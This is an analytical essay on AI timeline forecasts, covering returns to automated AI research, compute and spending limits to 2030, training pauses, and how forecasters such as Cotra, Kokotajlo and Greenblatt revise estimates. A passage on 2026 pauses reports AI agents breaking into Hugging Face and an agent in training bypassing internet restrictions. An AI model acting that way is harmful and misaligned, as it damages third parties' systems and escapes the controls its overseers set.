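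Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the first, computing power and researchers replace each other easily. The second accounts for the increasing computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models, and its estimate of σ is about zero, which means the two can hardly replace each other.

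One version counts a company's research compute, and the other counts how many full-size experiments that compute can run. If research compute grows tenfold but a full-size experiment also takes ten times as much compute as before, the first count grows tenfold and the second stays the same. Whitfill and Wu couldn't tell from their data which count matters, and they acknowledged that their measures of research compute and wages were weak.

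Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training to a given level of performance takes half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. This works only if small experiments are informative, because the number of full-size experiments that a fixed set of chips can run stays the same. Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed. Developers can already predict some results from very small runs, and more research could improve those predictions, but a small run may show little about what works at the largest scale.

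AI could also learn more from each experiment by choosing better ones. The AI Futures Model relies on this effect, which it represents as growing research taste. Human researchers with the same computing budget differ in how much they discover, so there is presumably room for improvement, but nobody knows how much.

A second difficulty with fixed chips is that the largest past gains in algorithmic efficiency grow with the scale of training, as Gundlach and colleagues found. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to use it. Without more chips, AI would then eventually stop improving, however good the algorithms became. The slowest of Tadepalli's four measurements, which gives returns of 0.1, counts only improvements that work equally well at every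 scale.

However, companies may have found algorithms suited to huge training runs because they were planning such runs. With a fixed number of chips, they would have reason to look for other improvements. So algorithmic progress may depend less on growing compute than the historical record suggests, and 0.1 is probably too pessimistic.

Training time also limits how often a company can replace its AI researchers with better ones, since a large run can last three months or more. The company could improve the same model repeatedly after its initial training, or use more efficient algorithms to shorten the run. But with returns of 1.25, the fifth doubling in the earlier table takes only 17 days, so training runs would have to get shorter quickly to keep up.

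Cunningham and colleagues consider Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive and suggest settling the matter with an experiment in which an AI company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compares their progress. This would be expensive, though less so with AI labour in place of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers' guesses are weak evidence, but they could still help because existing estimates of σ range from zero to well above 1.

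### What if people still do part of the research?

The condition r > 1 assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli studied the period when AI is still taking over tasks one by one, and found that two kinds of progress are necessary. AI has to become cheaper to run on tasks it can already do, which he calls efficiency, and it has to learn to do more tasks, which he calls capability.

With fixed hardware, AI research can keep accelerating only if the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability both exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit the pace of research. More capable AI can take over more of those tasks, but if it needs as much compute to run as before, the same amount of AI labour is spread more thinly.

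The efficiency returns are 1.07, as shown in the table of estimates. For capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizons. He assumed that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and used 96 METR tasks to estimate how much work lies beyond each length. On his central figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. After removing horizon growth from larger training runs, he got capability returns of 3.45.

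Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their ranges. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of the draws, capability returns in 85%, and both in 49%. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much published estimates differ. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result.

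The capability figure looks too high. METR chose its tasks for testing, and their lengths needn't match those of tasks in AI research. Tadepalli's central figures imply that the share of work left to people was falling by about 72% every half-year. Anthropic's figure for the share of research that Claude leads, 26% in August 2026, implies that the share it doesn't lead fell by only about 25% in half a year. Using the slower rate in his formula gives capability returns of about 0.8 instead of 3.45. Leading a task is a stricter standard than being able to do it, so 0.8 may be too low, but efficiency isn't clearly the limiting factor.

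His model also leaves out the compute used for experiments, as he points out. It therefore doesn't account for the main objection to a software intelligence explosion, and the 49% estimate would probably be lower if it did. But he also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes far better than people at choosing research directions, which could make acceleration more likely.

### How strong is the loop in 2026?

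Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it works today, with people still involved. They break it into three links and multiply them:

returns to research × rise in research effort per point of AI capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. Improving algorithms by a factor of 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index, so the product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach this threshold.

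The actual figure seems to be below the threshold. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and labour is only one input to research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that is a gain of only 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger to sustain itself. Ramez Naam, who also disputes METR's trend, reads the evidence similarly and thinks the loop must become 5 to 10 times stronger.

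An average over 16 points may hide a recent rise, though. If productivity first doubled over 12 points and then doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, and OpenAI's behaviour supports this. In July 2026 the company reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. It is unlikely to have taken that compute away from other research unless the AI was useful.

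Anthropic calculated the share of its model research that Claude leads by dividing the work into 378 categories and weighting each by the staff time it takes. The company also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

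These results can all be true if faster coding alone soon stops helping much, as the AI Futures Model assumes. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, since AI may write longer programs. The pace of progress is the most relevant of the three measures, and it has changed the least.

Anthropic and OpenAI measured all of these series themselves, each using its own definitions. Outsiders can't repeat the measurements. Anthropic, for example, hasn't published its list of tasks or the rating for each one. Both companies have reasons to make their models look useful and, now that regulators are paying attention, to make the loop look under control.

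Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Eth, Davidson, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, also judge that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They base this on the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, so their agreement isn't independent support.

Crossing the threshold might speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, and further progress would depend on the other process. Some improvements are also tightly limited. A program that uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can never become more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can quickly check the result, such as in making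 a model run more efficiently, and less with designing new kinds of model. In that case, progress could speed up for a while and then depend again on people and larger training runs.

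## What happens to the forecasts if compute growth slows?

Many compute-based forecasts put much of their probability in the next few years and spread the rest over decades. Epoch AI's adjusted version of the Direct Approach, for example, had a median of 2029 for TAI but a 90th percentile of 2084. This is partly because these models give the probability that a project can meet the compute requirement by a given year. If the compute used in the largest training run grows tenfold in a year, the forecast gains all the probability assigned to requirements within that order of magnitude. It gains much less in a year of slow growth.

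Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs up to ten orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than today's largest training run, and gives each OOM a 10% chance of containing the requirement. The probability of AGI then rises by 10 percentage points a year if effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, but by only 3 points a year if growth slows to a doubling each year, or 0.3 OOMs.

The table gives the number of years until the forecast reaches each probability. In the middle column, growth slows after four years.

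| Probability of AGI | 1 OOM a year throughout | 1 OOM for four years, then 0.3 | 0.3 OOM a year throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 7.3 | 16.7 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 15.7 | 25 |
| 90% | 9 | 20.7 | 30 |

The slowdown doesn't affect the 25% date, but it delays the median by more than two years and the 90% date by almost twelve. If AGI hasn't arrived after four years, the chance that it arrives in the fifth is 17% with continued growth and 5% with the slowdown. Cotra's 2022 forecast had a similar drop in the yearly chance of AGI at 2040.

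### How large could a training run be in 2030?

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of four physical limits would allow by the end of the decade. It measured chips in equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip most leading developers used at the time.

| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
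| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delay | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The last limit exists because a model processes its data in a sequence of steps, and adding chips doesn't remove the time they need to exchange results at each step.

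Taking the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible, limited first by power and then by chips. Meta used 27 megawatts to train Llama 3.1 405B. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power required by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or roughly 6 GW.

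The ceiling is about 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest training run of known size. If training compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it will reach the ceiling during 2029. Physical limits therefore don't rule out fast growth for most of the decade, but leave little room for it afterwards.

Later work mostly agrees. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found that the main trends could continue to 2030. Epoch AI also reported a study with the electricity research institute EPRI, which projected that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW. According to Epoch AI, one of the largest data centres so far, built by Amazon for Anthropic in Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of power capacity and cost $35 billion. By November 2026, Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest in the world. The record for computing capacity at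 one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Some of the limits could apply sooner. Erdil (2024) thought that moving data between chips would become a constraint above 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the overall ceiling, unless developers found ways to process much more data at each step. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months, because beyond that length a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and algorithms. Based on how fast runs have lengthened recently, this would cut growth in training compute from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster.

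Data may be scarcer too. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that models which use only part of their network for each token may need 240 training tokens per parameter, compared with the 20 that Epoch AI assumed. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens, more than the 240 trillion in all of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Developers can repeat data about five times with little loss, but a run at Epoch AI's ceiling would still need nearly 600 trillion different tokens, near the low end of its estimate of the supply. The shortage would make large runs harder but wouldn't rule them out.

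### Can spending keep up?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the 4 to 16 gigawatts needed for one leading training run in 2030 would cost $200 billion to $800 billion.

Companies are already spending on this scale, though on many data centres at once. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Microsoft had lowered its planned spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, not because it lacked money.

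Shortages have also appeared elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, as the limits on AI chip production in 2025. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Chips serving customers can't train models at the same time, but high prices also encourage suppliers to build more.

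The leading developers have so far increased their compute faster than the supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model includes a similar one-off source of growth.

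After that, fourfold growth would require world spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or almost 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such spending is possible only if AI has already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Current forecasts are far below that. Bank of America estimates that the large data-centre companies will spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). This is about 60% more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026, though the bank may be counting additional companies. Spending that much would leave them about $163 billion short of cash.

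Sources disagree about whether lenders will cover such gaps. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, but Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that capital is unlikely to be the immediate bottleneck. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and investors lent nearly the whole amount. Most of the debt for its chips carries 5.75% interest because Broadcom, which helps make them, has promised to cover part of any losses. A smaller portion without that promise carries 8.5%.

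The example is good evidence that lenders would finance tens of billions, but it doesn't show that they would finance trillions. The loans also rely on guarantees from stronger companies. Google supports the data-centre loans, and its parent, Alphabet, spent $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that this was its second such quarter in a row.

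Construction time may limit compute growth more than the total amount of money does. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Renting chips takes almost no time, a data centre takes one to two years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next, so the delays accumulate. If OpenAI kept growing at its past rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030, but with these delays it would reach that level around 2035. The estimate is rough, since xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

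None of this had clearly slowed the leading companies by late 2026. Epoch AI found that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The slowdown is forecast for roughly 2027 to 2030.

### From slower compute to later dates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need compute. The result is:

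g(horizon) = ε × (1 + s) × g(compute)

A 1% rise in training compute raises the horizon by ε percent if algorithms stay the same, and a 1% rise in experimental compute eventually improves algorithms by s percent. Whitfill and colleagues estimated ε at about 0.45 and cited a value of about 0.95 for s. On these figures, the horizon grows at about 0.9 times the rate of compute, and almost half of the effect comes through algorithms. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve that of the horizon.

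They tested part of this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so the theory predicts a straight line between the logarithms of compute and horizon. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for how each model's compute was split between size and data. The line flattened slightly at the top, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

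They then used OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the old trend implies. As in the table above, harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress has to happen after growth has slowed. If the slight flattening in their test is real, the delays would be much longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

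Horizons have since grown faster than in their data, doubling about every four months instead of seven. At that pace, horizons would reach one month at 50% success in mid-2027, before the slowdown, so only longer tasks would be delayed. The speed-up is also evidence against a strict link between horizons and compute. Doubling every seven months means growing 3.3-fold a year, and doubling every four months means growing 8-fold, but OpenAI's compute grew only about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. A one-off shift of compute into reinforcement learning, which Kokotajlo suspects happened, could explain the difference.

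### Could algorithms or automation make up for it?

The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum about his series on AI and compute. Others expect better algorithms, or AI that does AI research, to replace the lost growth. The disagreement is largely about how slower compute growth would affect algorithmic progress.

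Suppose AGI is 5 orders of magnitude of effective compute away, physical compute grows 5-fold a year, and algorithms improve 3-fold a year. Now suppose the growth rate of physical compute halves on a log scale, to about 2.2-fold a year.

| What happens to algorithms | Total growth, OOMs a year | Years to AGI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No slowdown in compute or algorithms | 1.18 | 4.3 |
| They continue at the same rate | 0.83 | 6.0 |
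| Their growth rate halves too | 0.59 | 8.5 |
| AI doubles their growth rate | 1.30 | 3.8 |

Whitfill and colleagues' model corresponds to the third row. If human researchers are added to it, halving compute growth lowers the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The model assumes that AI labour can't replace experiments, which rules out the fourth row. Estimates of how well AI labour can replace them conflict, so the choice between these rows is still largely a judgement.

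The effect of a compute slowdown on AGI timelines may depend less on its size than on whether it comes before AI can do much of the research. If Kokotajlo is right that an automated coder arrives around mid-2028, AI could be doing much of the research before compute growth falls very far. If the automated coder arrives in the early 2030s, the slowdown comes first and delays the AI that was expected to compensate for it. Two forecasters who differ slightly on that date can therefore differ by many years on AGI. Automation might also shorten construction times, as Epoch AI suggests, but that requires capable robots as well as better software.

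### What the models leave out

Cotra and Davidson both forecast what developers could do if nothing stopped them, and neither modelled outside events such as regulation or war. One reader of Cotra's 2022 revision argued that this could be the largest omission. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that ignored it would look bad. Governments already restrict nuclear power and human cloning, and they could control chip factories easily because these cost billions and are hard to hide. Another reader replied that people dismiss warning signs until it is too late, and that AI would become a partisan issue as soon as it affected daily life.

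In 2026, AI companies themselves paused some of their work after accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

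On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and the company announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

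By 17 November, Epoch AI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, along with Anthropic's Fable 5.2, so the September pause didn't hold back newer models for long. But OpenAI may have done much of Astra's training before the pause, and in early December it was still unclear whether it had lifted all its restrictions.

A two-week pause barely affects a compute-based forecast. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, it rises by about 10% in two weeks, so losing that growth delays AGI by two weeks at most. If only one company pauses, the delay is also no longer than its lead over the next company.

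A long pause in training is different from a slowdown in compute, because companies may keep buying chips during the pause. A developer that quadruples its chips each year would end a six-month pause with twice as many, and its next run could be as large as if it had never stopped. The first new model could be a bigger jump than usual, but progress wouldn't catch up completely, because the developer would have lost the lessons and revenue from the runs it skipped. A limit on chip production would also slow progress in every later year.

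A forecast conditional on progress "as fast as technically feasible" assumes that nobody deliberately delays AGI. To get an overall probability, a forecaster has to account for the chance of a delay. If the forecast gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and there is a 30% chance of a delay long enough to push AGI past 2030, the overall probability is 35%.

This calculation assumes that delays are equally likely whether AGI is near or far, but the events of 2026 suggest they are more likely when it is near. The companies paused because their models had become capable enough to break into other organisations' systems. Suppose a long delay has a 50% chance in the worlds where AGI would otherwise arrive by 2030 and a 10% chance in the rest. The average is still 30%, but the probability of AGI by 2030 falls to 25%, because delays are most common in the worlds where it would have arrived early.

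When a forecast assumes no major disruption to compute growth, whether it has failed depends on whether that assumption held. If governments stop all large training runs in 2028, the absence of AGI in 2035 is little evidence against the forecast. Interruptions of only a few weeks, however, wouldn't explain an error of years.

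## How do forecasters revise their estimates, and how should they?

Most people who have published a date for advanced AI have since changed it, some several times. The table lists the main revisions since 2020 and the milestone each one refers to. Cotra's latest medians come from a 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who compared them with his own. The two group forecasts come from Metaculus's list of questions on AGI (July 2026) and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

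| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | Median about 2050 |
| Cotra | August 2022 | Transformative AI, with automated AI research now enough | Median about 2040 |
| Cotra | Spring 2026 | AI research parity | Median early 2030 |
| Cotra | Spring 2026 | AI production parity | Median mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo | 2023, repeated about a year later | AGI | Median 2027 |
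| Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2026 | Automated coder | Median early 2030s |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Earlier by about as much as Kokotajlo's |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder, if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible | Slightly earlier than in April |
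| Greenblatt | Start of 2025 | Full automation of AI research | 25% by the start of 2029, 50% by the start of 2033 |
| Greenblatt | 2025, after GPT-5 | Full automation of AI research | 15% and 45% by the same dates |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Full automation of AI research | About 26% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Median August 2028, later than in August 2025 |
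| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April to May 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Cotra's successive dates, each ten years earlier than the last, are forecasts of different things. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she defines parity in a field as the point at which removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the people. AI production covers everything needed to make and run AI, from chip factories to power plants. Parity in production is probably closer than parity in research to what she meant by transformative AI in 2020. She warns that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple their median time to it.

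### Changes of definition

Greenblatt's revisions are the easiest to follow because he kept returning to one question. Even so, his 2026 post gives both a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028 and about a 26% chance of full automation, which he defined as the point where firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%. His 25% from the start of 2025 was for full automation, so that estimate rose by about one point. Comparing the 25% with the 30% for parity would wrongly suggest a rise of five points.

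Kokotajlo also cut the required time horizon from three years to one, which is harder to classify. He kept the same milestone but changed his mind about which test result would indicate that AI had reached it. Such a change can be justified by evidence, but it is still worth reporting separately from his shorter doubling time, because a reader might accept METR's measurements and reject his judgement about what they mean.

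The August 2026 forecasts also changed meaning. The AI Futures Project had implied in its documentation that its dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, although some of the project's authors had explicitly assumed none. The new forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. For any author who had been allowing for delays, this change makes the date earlier even if nothing new has been learned about AI.

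Readers also can't convert one milestone's forecast date into another's by adding the expected delay between them. Greenblatt's median dates for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at everything are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a gap of about 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035.

The median dates for two milestones can be further apart than the median time between them, because each step might take a very long time. Suppose each of two steps has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for either step is one year. But the chance that both are quick is only 36%, so the median for the two together is 11 years. The medians for the two milestones are then ten years apart, even though the second step will probably take only one.

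### What a revision should look like

When the question stays the same, Bayes' rule gives the size of a revision:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the forecast event will happen than if it won't. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. When Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, her odds rose from 0.18 (0.15/0.85) to 0.54 (0.35/0.65), which implies a ratio of about 3. But she had also loosened her definition of transformative AI. If that alone would have raised her probability from 15% to 22%, her other reasons account for a ratio of only 1.9.

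Greenblatt's two revisions each changed his odds by about a factor of two. Lowering his probability of full automation by 2029 from 25% to 15% implies that he thought what he saw in 2025 was 1.9 times as likely if full automation would not come by then as if it would. Raising it from 15% to 26% implies that he thought the next evidence was twice as likely if full automation would come by then.

A forecaster also shouldn't expect their estimate to rise or fall on average. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30% and would raise it to 45% if progress is fast next year, which they think is 40% likely. Slow progress must then lower the estimate to 20%, because 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 20 = 30. If slow progress would instead leave the estimate at 30%, the forecaster should already be at 36%.

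This rule applies to probabilities, but median dates can drift predictably. If AGI has a constant 25% chance of arriving in each year, the median is always 2.4 years away. Every year without AGI moves the median date a year later, although the forecaster has learned nothing about the yearly chance. This effect may explain some of the delay in the Metaculus median.

Calibration also limits how often a forecaster should make large moves. Someone who starts at 15% should reach 90% at most one time in six. If they reached it more often, and nine-tenths of those events then occurred, more than 15% of all the events would occur. Swings back and forth are limited too. The squares of a calibrated forecaster's changes, summed until the question is settled, add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. If p is 25%, that total is about 0.19. The squares of Greenblatt's two changes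 add up to 0.02, so his reversal is not excessive.

Cotra's medians have only moved earlier, while Kokotajlo's have moved both ways, which Kokotajlo and colleagues highlighted in the subtitle of their April update. Three or four revisions are too few to show bias. If transformative AI does arrive around 2030, even forecasters who reasoned perfectly will have to move their estimates earlier if they started at 2050.

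A reader of Astral Codex Ten was more suspicious of Cotra's 2022 revision. She had attributed it mostly to thinking and talking with people, and the reader saw no reason why more thinking should happen to shift her estimate in the same direction as the general mood. The reader conceded that she revised it before ChatGPT came out. The objection is partly fair, because further thought should be as likely to produce reasons for later dates as for earlier ones, unless the first estimate was biased.

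### Only surprises count

Lifland and colleagues said in the comments on their August update that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had not affected their forecast, because their model already assumed that a more powerful system would appear every few months.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin applied the same rule to a whole year's news in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), comparing each development with what he had expected. METR's horizons had kept doubling every four months, which impressed him but did not change his forecast. Five things moved it earlier: useful AI agents, soaring revenue, Anthropic's reports of faster research, an unexpectedly strong model from a new training run, and evidence that longer thinking costs less than he had believed. AI's continued weakness at messy work moved it later, and the net change was about one year.

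Wiblin's last reason for an earlier date was that he had withdrawn an update toward a later one. In January, he had argued that AI was getting its results by spending more and more on each answer and might end up costing more than people. Redwood Research then found that the cost of successful AI work on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of the human cost.

His list probably counts some evidence more than once. Better coding models would produce useful agents, higher revenue and faster research at Anthropic, so these three pieces of evidence are only partly independent. Multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for each would move the forecast too far.

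### When AGI doesn't arrive

Each larger training run that fails to produce AGI is also evidence that AGI requires more compute. Barnett's 2023 estimate of the requirement is centred on 10^32 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude. Suppose the largest runs have now reached 10^29 effective FLOP without producing AGI. That is one standard deviation below the centre, so the forecaster removes the 16% of the normal distribution that lies below that point and scales up the rest, which raises the median requirement to 10^32.6 FLOP.

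The date can still move earlier. Suppose the forecaster started in January 2023, when the largest run was about 10^25 FLOP, and expected effective compute to grow 2.5-fold a year. The median date was then mid-2040. The table compares the position in late 2026 after growth at that rate with the position after 12-fold annual growth.

| | 2.5-fold growth, as expected | 12-fold growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
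| Largest run by late 2026 (effective FLOP) | 10^26.5 | 10^29 |
| Probability removed | 3% | 16% |
| New median requirement (FLOP) | 10^32.1 | 10^32.6 |
| Years left at the same growth rate | 14 | 3.3 |
| New median date | Late 2040 | Early 2030 |

When compute grows 12-fold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, AGI's absence delays the forecast date by only about seven months, because it raises the estimated compute requirement by 0.6 orders of magnitude. The unexpectedly fast growth brings the date forward by more than ten years. A forecaster can therefore be right to raise the requirement and move the date earlier in the same revision.

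Removing the full 16% assumes that a large enough run would have produced AGI at once, but developers might have the compute and still need better data or another year of work. If there is an even chance that AGI would not yet have appeared after a large enough run, the forecaster should remove only half of the probability below 10^29, and the median rises to 10^32.3. The revision should also depend on what the trained systems can do. A system that can do a fifth of AI research at 10^29 FLOP is evidence for a lower compute requirement for AGI than a system that can do none.

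The AI Futures Project said that a year's evidence should reduce the forecast's uncertainty on average but could easily increase it. Uncertainty can rise if the evidence suggests that AI is further away, because the remaining probability then spreads over later years, when compute and staff grow more slowly and each year brings less progress.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Until 2030, forecasters who predict AGI in that year can grade only their predictions for the years before it. *AI 2027* made this possible by describing the future in detail. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team accepted a lower chance of being right in exchange for specific claims, and that theScenario's schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

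In early 2026 the team compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. Progress on the quantitative predictions had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%.

The scenario starts in April 2025, and the project calculates that full coding automation arrives 21 months later. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would take 28 months and arrive in August 2027. At 65% it would arrive in December 2027, and at 60% in March 2028. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast for the automated coder one month earlier because of this method.

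The measured pace depends heavily on how the grader averages the predictions. In the first round, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and it did not want compute to dominate. Before the August round, it dropped some older predictions and began estimating separately how much public and internal models help researchers. The rise from 65% therefore reflects both faster progress and changes to the grading.

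The scenario's largest error was about how many Americans would name AI as an important issue. One critic suggested leaving this prediction out, since public attention doesn't make AI more capable, and Kokotajlo agreed that perhaps they should have. That is sensible for a forecast of capabilities, but dropping the worst prediction after seeing the result makes the forecaster's record look better.

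Scaling the calendar also assumes that the rest of the scenario will run at the same pace. In the first grading, the team allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the start of takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028. The August calculation leaves this allowance out. The predictions graded so far mostly concern steady progress, so they provide little evidence about the rapid acceleration that the scenario describes afterwards, which is its most disputed part. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which has not happened.

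Another forecast that can soon be checked is Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance. He credited the company for making a prediction at all, but wanted a more precise claim and some intermediate predictions. Suppose Anthropic's own probability was 50%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, the result favours Greenblatt's estimate by 0.94/0.5, or about 2 to 1. If it does, the result favours Anthropic's by 0.5/0.06, or about 8 to 1. A miss would be only moderate evidence against the company's view, which is why the lack of intermediate predictions matters.

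### Cotra's corrections

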